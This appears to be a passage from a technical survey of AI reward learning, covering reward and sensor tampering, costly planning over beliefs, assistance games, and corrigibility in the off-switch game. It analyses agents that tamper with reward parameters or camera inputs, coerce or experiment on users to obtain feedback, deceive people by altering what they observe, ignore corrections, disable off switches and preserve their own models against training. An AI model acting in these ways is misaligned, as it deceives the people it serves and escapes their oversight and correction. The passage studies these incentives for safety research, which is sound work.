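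Users' preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed them, and accurate recommendations changed them faster because they showed people more of what they already liked. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not intended to influence it are unlikely to do harm. They know of no general way to prove stability. The implementation of a reward function may be stable if the designers can isolate it, but users' taste in articles was unstable even in this small simulation.

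### Whether any baseline is neutral

All these methods measure influence against some default, and critics can object that no default is neutral. A recommender has to show something, and even random articles change what people like. Advertisements and other algorithms are part of the natural course of a person's preferences, so using that course as the default treats their influence as legitimate. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* adds that mathematics alone cannot determine which influence is acceptable. If Bob's rewards and transitions stay the same but the story around them is different, changing who he is can look desirable.

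The best reply is that a baseline has to be fixed to remove the incentive, so that the agent cannot gain by changing it, but it does not have to be neutral. Farquhar and his co-authors therefore ask for a trustworthy default policy, since people can judge trustworthiness without first agreeing on what neutrality means. Carroll and his co-authors accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, but still find it useful for analysing influence. They argue that designers have more reason to be cautious where nobody can say what inaction would be.

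This reply works for incentives but leaves open whose preferences the agent should serve. ParetoUD still depends on that choice because, although it considers every reachable reward function and privileges none, it compares each policy with inaction. For a news recommender, inaction could mean an empty page, a list in date order, or the recommender the company used last year. A policy that improves on an empty page under every reward function may be worse than the date-ordered list under some of them.

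## The cost of computation

Even with the right likelihood or the right safe policy, a designer must still build an agent that can compute how to act on it. An agent with a fixed reward function only needs to predict which states its actions lead to, but when the reward function is latent, each action also changes what the agent will know about the user, and its later actions depend on that knowledge. The agent therefore plans over pairs of a state and a belief, where a belief is a probability distribution over the possible intended reward functions.

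### Counting futures

Suppose the agent can choose among 4 actions at each step, each action leads to one of 2 next states, and the user then gives one of 2 kinds of feedback. Each step has $4 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 = 16$ branches, so after ten steps there are $16^{10}$ futures, or about $10^{12}$. Algorithm 4, the procedure for direct learning, calculates a separate posterior to score each future. At a million posteriors per second, a computer would need almost 13 days to choose one action, or about nine years if there were two more steps.

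An agent with a fixed reward function can work backwards from the last step and store one value for each state at each step, instead of going through its possible futures one by one. This works because how it reached a state doesn't matter once it is there. In a grid with 100 states, 4 actions and ten steps, the agent makes 4,000 evaluations.

An agent with a latent reward can use the same method if it stores a value for each pair of state and belief. Algorithm 4 seems to rule this out, because it scores early states with data that arrive later. On average, however, the later data make no difference. For a state $s_i$ that the agent reaches with the record $h_i$,

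$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(s_i; \Theta^R_*) \mid H_m\big] \;\Big|\; h_i\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_i; \Theta^R_*) \mid h_i\big]$$

because a Bayesian agent's expected later belief equals its present one. The planner can therefore score each state with the belief that the agent holds on reaching it, and merge all histories that lead to the same state and the same belief.

How much this saves depends on how often beliefs coincide. Suppose the agent only needs to learn whether rocks are welcome, and each "yes" or "no" from the user is equally reliable. Ten answers can form 1,024 sequences, but the posterior depends only on how many were "yes", which leaves 11 beliefs. With 100 states, the planner then has at most 1,100 pairs of state and belief to consider at the last step. If the user comments on five kinds of object at every step, there may be as many as $11^5 = 161{,}051$ beliefs.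 If the reliability of an answer also depends on where the agent is and what it has just done, as it must in a likelihood that covers tampering, few beliefs coincide exactly. The planner then has to treat similar beliefs as equal or consider only a sample of them.

### What complexity theory says

Direct learning is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the whole state. The hidden part is the intended reward function. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that planning in a POMDP over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the problem, and computer scientists do not expect a fast general method to exist. An agent that can see the whole state can find the best plan in polynomial time.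 In 2003 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon published a proof that POMDP planning with no limit on the number of steps is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case whether some plan achieves a given value.

These theorems concern the hardest cases of a broad class. The intended reward function is easier to handle than most hidden variables because it stays the same while the agent acts and, in the simplest models, is the only thing the agent can't see. Some planning methods use this structure by representing uncertainty only about the hidden part. The theorems rule out relying on a fast method that solves all POMDPs, but they don't show that the calculation is infeasible for every direct learner.

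### A rule for every possible wish

So far the designer has specified how the user behaves. In an assistance game, the user may also adapt to the machine, so solving the game requires finding both strategies together.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from an earlier reduction of the game to a POMDP with a single decision-maker. This imaginary coordinator instructs both players but doesn't know what the person wants. It therefore cannot simply choose an action for the person, and has to choose a rule that assigns an action to every possible reward function. In the paper's cooking example, one such rule is to prepare bread if the person wants a sandwich and tomatoes if the person wants soup. With $A^H$ and $A^M$ as the players' sets of actions and $\Theta$ as the set of possible reward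 functions, the coordinator has

$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |A^M|$$

options at each step. With 4 human actions and 10 reward functions there are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ rules. If the machine also has 4 actions, the coordinator must compare about 4.2 million options.

Malik and colleagues avoid most of this work by using the fact that the person knows the reward function. The planner works backwards, so when it considers a step it already has the machine's planned response to each human action. For a state $s$ of the world and a reward function $\theta$, it can calculate what each action is worth to the person:

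$$Q_H(s, a^H; \theta) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^M)\; V_{a^H}(s'; \theta)$$

Here $V_{a^H}$ is the value of the plan the machine follows after seeing $a^H$. A rational person takes the action with the highest value. In the example, the planner needs $10 \cdot 4 = 40$ such values for each state and machine plan, and can discard all rules but the best one. The paper proves that the solution is still optimal and that the time and memory needed for each step fall by a factor of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$.

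They tested the method on the cooking game with two ingredients.

| Possible recipes | Standard exact method | Method of Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of 16 GB of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of 16 GB of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Adding ingredients slowed computation more than adding recipes, because ingredients add actions for both players. With three ingredients, the new method took five seconds, while the standard one had not finished after two hours.

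The method also works for an imperfect person, as long as the person's choices depend on the values $Q_H$, as those of a Boltzmann-rational person do. But the solution relies on the person being willing to teach. In a test with four recipes, simulated people who followed this solution got the right meal more than 90% of the time. Those who cooked as if they were alone got it about 70% of the time if they were rational, and about 40% if they made mistakes.

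The saving removes the rules, but the robot must still plan over beliefs. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), this is still too slow to do while the robot is working with someone. Similarly, a direct learner needs no rules, because its designer has fixed the likelihood in advance, but it still has to anticipate what it will learn.

### AssistanceZero

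Earlier experiments with assistance games used small grids and about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11×10×10 locations, and only the person can see the house plan. The reward is 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one. There are more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are impossible at any given moment.

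No computer can store a posterior over $10^{400}$ houses, so the assistant uses a neural network that predicts, for each location, how likely each of the ten block types is to belong there. These 11,000 probabilities are enough to calculate the expected reward of placing a block, because the reward is a sum over individual blocks. The same network predicts the person's next action, proposes actions for the assistant and estimates how much reward will follow.

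AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. In an assistance game the search cannot look up the rewards or the person's replies, so it uses the network's predictions. For each simulated step:

1. The search chooses an action for the assistant, favouring those that look good or that it has rarely tried.
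2. It draws an action for the person from the network's predictions.
3. It adds both actions to the simulated history, and the network makes a new prediction of the house from the longer history.
4. It scores the step with this new prediction.

Because the belief changes along each simulated path, the search can recognise that waiting for the person's next move may be useful.

Laidlaw and colleagues mainly compared AssistanceZero with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that learns actions directly from rewards and does not plan. They first paired each assistant with a simulated person who imitated recorded players. The simulated person placed or removed about 200 blocks when working alone. The best PPO assistant reduced that number to 191 and built 7% of the house, while AssistanceZero reduced it to 158 and built 27%. The researchers think PPO failed because it had to learn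 what to build and how to help from the same noisy rewards. Most of its early attempts to place a block were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing.

They also trained an assistant to imitate an expert human helper. A more capable simulated person needed 245 actions alone, 241 with the imitator and 179 with AssistanceZero. In a study with real people, 16 participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and an expert human helper 4.0. Participants often praised AssistanceZero for learning from corrections. After someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

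In the experiments, a network without memory, which cannot accumulate evidence about the plan, contributed nothing to the house. But a trained assistant did just as well when the researchers switched off the computationally intensive search and let the network choose actions directly, so it was only needed during training.

Training also relied on information that designers usually lack. The researchers had a collection of houses to draw goals from, and they could show the learning algorithm the true plan after each episode. They measured helpfulness, not resistance to tampering. The game gave little opportunity to test that resistance because the assistant could only move around and place or remove blocks.

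### Later work on assistance games

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, ask what efficient algorithms can guarantee. Their version of the game has many separate rounds. In each round, the person sees a preference and acts once, and then the assistant responds once. Even this simple game has $4^{10} \cdot 4^4$, or about 268 million, joint strategies when there are 10 preferences and each player has 4 actions.

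Their algorithms run in polynomial time, and over many rounds the players' average reward is at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, an equality between two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe is false. The result does not carry over directly to direct learning, because the assistant sees the reward after every round, which a direct learner never does. The rounds also do not build on one another, so the result does not cover long-term planning.

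Other researchers use language models. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) models a conversation as an assistance game in which the assistant can ask questions or act. It fixes a model of the user, which again leaves a POMDP, and chooses questions by how much the answers are likely to improve the result. In the experiments, a language model plays the user and is given the user's true or supposed intention. This makes the likelihood easy to compute, but the likelihood's accuracy depends on how closely the language model resembles real users.

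### The second simulation

Under Algorithm 5, a counterfactual agent simulates both the actual future and a counterhistorical alternative for each policy it considers. The alternative is a counterfactual history that follows the safe policy from the first step of the episode. At step 900 of a 1,000-step episode, the actual future is 100 steps long and the counterfactual history is 1,000, so the agent simulates about eleven times as many steps as it would for the actual future alone. This ratio grows as the episode goes on.

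Given a value of the intended parameters, the counterfactual history in Algorithm 5 doesn't depend on the policy, so a programmer could simulate it once for each candidate value and reuse the result for every policy. This doesn't work if the designer wants chance events to turn out the same way in both histories, because each imagined future then provides different evidence about those events.

The agent also needs enough samples. In the earlier example, the user is equally likely to value a rock at +1 or −1. Asking first is worth ½ on average, and stepping on the parameter tile before delivering the rock is worth 0. But a single sample gives 1 or 0 for asking and 1 or −1 for the tile. If Everitt and Hutter's algorithm draws one independent sample for each policy, the tile looks strictly better a quarter of the time. With 100 samples for each policy, this would almost never happen. The agent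 has no motive to tamper however many samples it draws, but with too few it may tamper by mistake.

### What shortcuts do to the agent's incentives

Any practical agent has to approximate, and an approximation can change what the agent has reason to do. In the earlier rock example, the rock is worth +1 to the user with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. The agent now has three steps, and in each it can wait, ask the user or deliver the rock. It can deliver the rock only once. Asking still gets a truthful answer but now carries a penalty of 0.05.

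| How the agent plans | What it does | Reward it expects | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over states and beliefs | Asks, and delivers if the rock is welcome | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| With its present average estimate | Delivers at once | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| With the most probable reward function | Delivers at once | 1 | 0.2 |
| With one reward function drawn at random and kept | Delivers at once in 60% of cases, otherwise never | 1 or 0 | 0.12 |
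| One step ahead | Delivers at once | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| As if it will know everything after the next step | Waits twice, then delivers | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Only the full planner asks the user about the reward. An agent that freezes its average estimate of the reward function behaves like the current-reward optimiser, so it has no incentive to manipulate the user's answers or to seek them.

Using the most probable reward function also ignores the chance of being wrong. If delivering the rock reduced the reward by 0.5, an agent using the average estimate would not deliver it, since $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$. An agent certain that the rock is worth 1 would still deliver it. *MindZero* (2026), which trains assistants to infer people's goals in a block-building task, describes the same danger. An assistant that commits to a goal too early can incur large penalties if it helps with the wrong task and has to change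 course.

Drawing several reward functions preserves the agent's motive to ask if the planner simulates the user's answers separately for each one. But a small sample can miss an unlikely but important wish. Suppose walking through a vase gains the agent 1 unit of reward, and there is a 1% chance that the user values the vase at 200 units. The expected loss is 2 units, so the agent should walk around the vase or ask. With 20 random draws, there is an 82% chance that none of them includes the valuable vase, in which case the agent plans as if the vase were certainly worthless.

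The last row of the table shows QMDP, a common shortcut that assumes all uncertainty will disappear after one step, whatever the agent does. Under this assumption, asking a question gains nothing. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that the assumption is correct in a special class of assistance games, because the person's first action reveals the goal to a machine that interprets it as teaching. They note that it is too optimistic in general.

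They also examine a robot that saves computation by interpreting people as if they were working alone. In their example, the robot and a person build one of two shapes from blocks. The person wants the shape that the robot thinks is less likely, and the next step towards it is to place a block at the side. Someone who wanted the other shape might place a block either at the side or on top. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, a block at the side cannot bring its confidence below one half, and it completes the wrong shape whatever the person does. A robot that expects to be taught infers the right shape, because a person who wanted the other one would have put the block on top. The first robot has no motive to resist the person, but the person has no effective way to correct it because it uses a simplified likelihood.

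Besides weakening the motive to learn, some shortcuts can give the assistant a reason to obstruct the person. To reduce noise, Laidlaw and colleagues trained some of their PPO assistants only on the reward from the assistant's own blocks. They warn that this changes the game the assistant is playing and could be dangerous, since the assistant may gain by preventing the person from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

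An approximate posterior can also give the agent a motive to manipulate its own beliefs. Suppose a neural network estimates what the user wants, but its training included few cases in which the agent had already moved the rock next to the goal area. In those cases, it wrongly estimates a 0.8 probability that the rock is welcome, however the user reacts. A planner using this estimate calculates an expected reward of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ for moving the rock there before delivering it, compared with 0.55 for asking. The average belief now depends on the agent's actions, so the learning process is riggable, even though exact Bayesian inference would have made it uninfluenceable.

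A designer can look for such errors by checking whether, for each action, the average of the predicted later beliefs equals the present belief. A planner that searches hard for high values will tend to find the actions that fail this check, so testing randomly chosen actions may miss the failures that matter most.

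## Incentives that remain: seeking information and altering the senses

Even with exact inference and unlimited computation, a direct learner or a counterfactual agent may still seek to learn more from the user's feedback, the one motive that Claims 8 and 9 allow. Designers often want this, since an agent that asks early avoids work that the user would later reject. But neither claim restricts how the agent gets its answers. Everitt and Hutter give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user.

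### Asking early and asking harmfully

Suppose an agent can deliver one rock a day for ten days. All ten rocks have the same value to the user, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The user is asleep before the first delivery and then away, and will answer questions on the fourth morning. Waking the user would get a truthful answer immediately but do harm worth 4.

| What the agent does | Average reward from rocks | Harm to the user | Total |
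|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks on the fourth morning | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Wakes the user at once | 5 | 4 | 1 |

If the agent's candidate reward functions mention only rocks and diamonds, it compares 5 with 3.5 and wakes the user.

Uninfluenceability does not rule this out. It guarantees that the agent cannot shift the average of what it will learn, which here is 0 whenever the user answers, but the agent can still choose how soon it becomes certain. In a harmless case from the grid experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, the parents are known to agree, and the agent asks the father because he is nearer. By the same reasoning, it would choose a parent it could frighten into answering sooner, as long as the answer remained truthful.

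The agent may also experiment on people. If it does not know whether the user cares about vases, it could break a cheap one and watch the user's reaction, which might help it decide how to treat a hundred others. A counterfactual agent could change a reward parameter just to see how the user corrects it.

Some researchers deliberately build machines that influence people in order to learn about those people. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses a game of hide and seek. The seeking robot knows the hider's possible routes but not which one the hider has chosen, and it tries to influence the hider into revealing the choice. In the version with physical robots, one of the researchers steered the hiding robot using its front camera and a map. Unlike a hider who has agreed to play such a game, the user of a household robot may not have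 consented to anything similar.

The most direct remedy is to include the harm in the reward. If the direct learner thinks there is an even chance that waking the user does harm worth 4, it expects a loss of 2. This exceeds the 1.5 it would gain from the earlier answer, so it waits. But this only works if the prior includes the harm and gives it enough weight. At the start, when information is most valuable, the agent also knows least about what the user minds.

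Everitt and Hutter suggest that uncertainty about future reward functions may itself make an agent more careful about side effects. They cite a 2020 paper by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli on attainable utility preservation. This method penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals, so the designer does not need to list every possible harm. Such a penalty might stop the agent from breaking vases, but it might not stop it from waking the user, because a sleepless night may barely change what the agent can achieve. A penalty of 2 for waking the user is enough in the example, but it would be too small if each rock were worth ten times as much, because the earlier answer would then gain the agent 15. But a very large penalty on every effect could deter the agent from asking polite questions.

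### When the three assumptions fail

Claims 8 and 9 assume that the feedback is private, that the reward depends only on states, and that the feedback reveals nothing about how the world works. If one of these assumptions fails, the agent may have other reasons to influence the feedback.

Privacy fails when other people or machines can see the feedback and react to it. Suppose a shop publishes its customers' ratings of a delivery robot, and a supplier sends more diamonds to highly rated robots. The diagram then contains the path

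$$A_1 \rightarrow D_2 \rightarrow S_3 \rightarrow R_3$$

which does not pass through any later action of the agent. A direct learner that bribes a customer for a good rating knows that the rating is worthless as evidence. It may still pay the bribe to get the diamonds.

The counterfactual design has a similar problem if others can read the implemented reward function. Suppose a second robot helps only machines whose rock parameter is −1, and the agent's parameter is +1. The agent can change its parameter to −1 without losing reward, because the implemented function no longer scores its behaviour. The second robot then relies on a parameter that does not determine the agent's behaviour.

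In an assistance game, what the robot has learned can affect the person's behaviour as well as its own. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac assume that both players know the robot's prior, so the person can calculate what the robot believes and choose actions accordingly. The robot may then have an incentive to influence the feedback in order to change what the person does next. The shared goal makes this less worrying, but Claim 8 no longer rules it out.

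The assumption of a state-based reward fails if the user values the feedback itself. Suppose a shop owner wants a robot to collect diamonds but also values each five-star rating at 0.5, and the robot learns the owner's wishes from the same ratings. A five-star rating then increases the reward even if it carries no information, so the robot has an incentive to solicit five-star ratings. A counterfactual agent would have the equivalent problem if its reward depended on the current parameters, for example because the user would have asked for a settings screen that shows only positive numbers.

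Feedback can also reveal how the world works. Suppose a diamond worth 1 lies behind one of two doors, and the agent has time to try only one. Guessing has an expected value of ½. If the agent flips a reward parameter and the user comes through the correct door to fix it, the agent learns which door to take. If the delay reduces the value by 0.2, tampering is worth 0.8. Everitt and Hutter warn of this kind of motive, in which an agent changes its reward function because the user's reaction may be informative.

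This last failure is usually milder than the other two. The feedback still affects the reward only through the agent's later actions, so the agent still seeks information, though not only about the user's wishes. But when others react to the feedback or the user values it for its own sake, the agent may prefer a particular rating whether or not it is accurate.

### Taping diamonds over the camera

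A latent reward function does not by itself prevent input tampering, because even the right function gives the wrong reward if its input is false. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with another version of the grid. The agent sees only the four tiles to its upper right, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its most recent view of the goal area. When the agent steps on a certain tile, a fake diamond appears in its view and stays in the same place in the view as the agent moves. Trying to add a fifth fake diamond removes them all.

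The agent gets the highest observed reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. It does not help if the agent knows for certain that the user values diamonds at +1, because the error is in the count. If $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the view depends on the world, the tampering path is

$$A_1 \rightarrow \Theta^O_2 \rightarrow O_2 \rightarrow R_2$$

The agent has some reason to leave the camera alone if it also needs the images to find its way. It loses that reason if the reward function has its own camera.

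One solution extends direct learning to the state of the world. The reward depends on the hidden state, and the agent uses its observations only as evidence about that state. Observations then affect the reward only through later actions, so the agent's only incentive is to make them more informative. A picture taped over the camera looks the same whether or not there is a diamond behind it, so it does not change the agent's belief about the diamond. However, the designer has to specify how to represent the state, how observations depend on it and what reward to assign to each represented state.

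The candidate reward functions must also describe the world, not the sensor. In 2016, Everitt and Hutter described a utility function that measures the reported reward. An agent with this function gets maximum utility by fixing its sensor at 1, even if it knows the report is false. A direct learner that gives such a function enough weight may therefore knowingly tamper with its sensor.

### Rewarding the whole record

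Another solution computes the reward from the agent's complete history of actions and observations, so the reward can depend on which deterministic policy the agent is following. If some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, then some history-based reward function rewards only that policy and so avoids input tampering (Claim 11). In the fake-diamond grid, this function would reward the agent only for taking one step up, moving right to push the real diamond into the goal area, and then stopping.

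This proves that a suitable reward function exists, but it has little practical use because a designer who knew the right policy could program it directly. A useful reward function would detect when a task is complete and let the agent work out how to complete it, but detecting completion is difficult if the agent can influence what the observations mean. A history-based reward also does not stop the agent from replacing the reward function, but a designer can remove the motive to do so by combining it with direct learning or the counterfactual design.

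### Rewarding what the agent believes

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a *delusion box*, a device with which an agent can rewrite its own observations. They argued that a reinforcement learner will use it once it is sure enough that the box exists. For example, if the agent earns on average 0.8 of the maximum reward without the box, their bounds imply that it will use the box once it is more than about 83% confident that the box exists.

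Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed computing utility from the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. Hibbard compared this with his concern for his dogs. He could not see or hear them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and watching a film would not change his beliefs about the real world.

The agent first learns a model $q$ from its actions and observations. It then evaluates a history $h$ by averaging over the hidden events $z$ that could have accompanied it:

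$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the agent can observe a switch that keeps its position for four steps and is then reset at random. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next position. If it watches the switch, it predicts three positions out of four with certainty and guesses the other, for an average of $(3 + \tfrac12)/4 = 0.875$. It can also overwrite its view of the switch, but in the long run it would then have to guess every time and would average only 0.5. The agent learned in training that the switch differs from its view, because the original position reappeared whenever the agent stopped overwriting.

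Hibbard acknowledged that two examples do not prove the method works for a broad class of agents. If the world is deterministic and the agent has learned it perfectly, the agent gains nothing from further observations, so it no longer has a reason to keep them accurate. The designer also has to describe the rewarded quantity before the agent has learned its model, and the agent may fail if nothing in the model matches that description. This is a form of the problem of attaching the reward to the right thing.

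Everitt and Hutter call this a belief-based reward. A *belief state* $B_t$ is the agent's internal summary of everything in its record that helps it predict the future. It could be a set of probabilities for the diamonds' positions, or the internal state of a neural network. The reward is $R(B_t; \Theta^R)$. Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that a utility function based on a learned model depends on the whole history, because the model does. A belief-based reward is therefore a special kind of history-based reward. It cannot capture any additional tasks, but it uses the agent's model to summarise the record.

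The agent's predictive model may change during training, and the same belief state may then mean something different. An agent that foresees this may have a reason to preserve its present model (Claim 12), for example by avoiding training that would teach it to distinguish diamonds from glass. An agent that plans as if it will always use its present model has no reason to influence later versions (Claim 13). Both claims assume that the implemented reward function is fixed and that the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

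Claim 13 prevents input tampering only if the reward function can tell from the agent's beliefs whether the task is complete. This has several requirements:

- The reward function must interpret the belief states correctly. Otherwise the agent can look for beliefs that the function misreads. Leaving the predictive model alone at least keeps the relation between beliefs and the world stable.
- The history must contain enough information to show progress on the task. The reward function can encourage this by paying only when completion is clear, which gives the agent a reason to keep its view unobstructed.
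- The belief states must represent that progress. A model that learns only to predict observations has no reason to keep track of something that will never affect them.

The fake-diamond grid can meet these requirements because the agent starts with a clear view and can remove the pictures later, so knowing where the real diamonds are helps predict what it will see. If pictures permanently covered the whole view, every later observation would be the same wherever the diamonds were, and remembering their positions would not improve the model's predictions during training.

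### An assistant that alters what the person sees

An assistant may also have reasons to alter the person's observations. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study games in which the person and the assistant each see only part of the world. An action *interferes* with the person's observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person more information. The assistant shares the person's goals, so it interferes only when this serves those goals.

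An assistant that shares a person's goals often does best by being open with them. Suppose it installs software that works half the time, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a report, the experiment's expected value is −0.5, so the person does not run it. The best assistant reveals its failures by turning on the error log, because the person can then run the experiment only if the installation worked, for an average of 0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant has no private information, there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which it does not interfere.

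In another example, the person sees a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the system. If the assistant can only hide entries, it does best to hide the incompatible ones. This removes information from the list, but a person who knows the assistant's rule can tell that the remaining versions are compatible. If interference is judged by whole policies instead of single actions, there is always an optimal policy that doesn't interfere. Hiding entries would also be unnecessary if the assistant could instantly and reliably tell the person what it knows, but explanations take time and people can misunderstand them.

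An assistant may also mislead a person to learn what they want. In one example, a person chooses between two computers on a shared cluster. The person has a strong preference about whether a machine has a graphics processor, and a weaker preference between two brands of ordinary processor. Neither available machine has a graphics processor, so the choice would reveal only the weaker preference. The assistant, which will later choose a machine for the person, can make one of the two appear to have a graphics processor and watch which one the person picks. The choice then reveals more about the intended reward, and Claim 8 does not rule out this deception.

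The motive depends on the person simply picking the machine that looks better. If the person and the assistant can freely tell each other what they know, then in at least one optimal solution the person acts naturally and the assistant does not interfere. Sharing all private information would also make planning easier by turning the game into an ordinary POMDP. Emmons and colleagues say "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities. Someone who takes the false graphics machine at face value could still be misled.

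Human error can provide a motive as well. Suppose one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which option is better. For a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$, the average results are

$$\text{summary: } 4 \cdot \frac{e^4}{e^4 + 1} \approx 3.93 \qquad\qquad \text{manual: } \frac12\left(\frac{e}{e+1} + 7 \cdot \frac{e^7}{e^7+1}\right) \approx 3.86$$

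so the assistant withholds the manual. The difference does not come from the manual's length, which the formula ignores. It arises because this model of the person makes more mistakes when little is at stake. Whether an assistant should withhold information from a real person therefore depends on how well the model describes that person's errors.

Emmons and colleagues simulated a person choosing among five products, each worth the sum of two numbers. The person could see one of the numbers. The assistant could see the other for some of the products, and it could hide products from the person. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only lowered the average reward. The more private information it had, the more it gained from hiding some of them. If the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which meant making the choice itself,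 even when it had less information than the person. The study used one simple game with no human participants, and it did not test assistants that interfere to learn preferences.

The paper suggests that future systems could disclose their interference to users and let users override it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) applies the same kind of model to a person deciding whether to switch off an assistant when both may have incomplete information.

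## Accepting correction, compared with optimising the current reward function

A latent-variable agent treats a correction as evidence about what it should do, and that evidence may be too weak to change its behaviour. Suppose a direct learner is 90% sure that the user values rocks at +1 rather than −1, and the user tells it to stop bringing them. Under the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 2$, a user who wants rocks says this 12% of the time and a user who doesn't says it 88%. The agent's confidence falls to 55%, so a rock still has a positive expected value and the agent keeps bringing them. A second correction lowers its confidence to 14%, and it stops. But if its likelihood model gives evening complaints the same probability whatever the user wants, no number of them will change its behaviour.

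A counterfactual agent disregards corrections for a different reason. If its safe policy is to stand beside the user, it would never have broken a vase under that policy. When the actual user adds a penalty for broken vases, the agent can correctly conclude that the counterfactual reward function doesn't contain that penalty. Repeating the correction doesn't help, because the agent already believes the user means it.

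Everitt and Hutter see no problem with an agent disregarding a correction that really is mistaken. But the agent may misjudge this, and the user then needs some way to overrule it. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with attempts to correct it, a term that Nate Soares and colleagues introduced in 2015. Everitt and Hutter distinguish two degrees of corrigibility in the 2019 version of their paper. A weakly corrigible agent has no incentive to prevent the user from changing its objective. A strongly corrigible agent also has an incentive to keep the means of correction working, and to avoid hard-to-reverse changes to the world or itself that the user may later object to.

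### The off-switch game

The case for expecting corrigibility from an agent that is uncertain about its reward comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person. The person knows $U$, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can bypass the person and act, for example by disabling its off switch. This yields $U$.
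- It can announce the action and wait. The person then either lets it proceed, which yields $U$, or switches it off, which yields 0.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.

A rational person lets the robot proceed only if $U$ is at least 0. Waiting is therefore worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$, and the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0) \;\geq\; 0$$

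The inequality is strict if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. The inequality is a case of the theorem that free information never lowers expected utility, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether $U$ is positive.

The result depends on the link between the person's decision and $U$. If lightning switched the robot off at random, waiting would yield some fraction of $\mathbb{E}[U]$, which is never better than the better of acting and switching off. An agent that assumes its reward function is correct also gains nothing by waiting, because it would consider any decision to overrule it a mistake. It therefore has a reason to disable the switch unless the person is perfectly rational.

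Suppose $U$ is +1 with probability $p$ and −1 otherwise, and the person makes the right decision with probability $r$. Waiting is then worth $pr - (1-p)(1-r) = p + r - 1$, and acting is worth $2p - 1$.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting without permission | Waiting for a rational person | Waiting for a person who is right 88% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
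| 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

With a rational person, the robot waits in every row. With the fallible person, it waits when it is 60% confident in the action and disables the switch when it is 90% confident. In this two-valued case, a robot that leans towards acting waits only if $p < r$, meaning it is less confident in the action than in the person's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

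For a normally distributed belief with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they prove that

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person lets the robot proceed, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decision follows $U$, and shrinks as the robot's best guess becomes more decisive. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions that the robot's belief is normally distributed and that the person makes Boltzmann-style errors. It shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics of its beliefs about $U$ and the person's irrationality.

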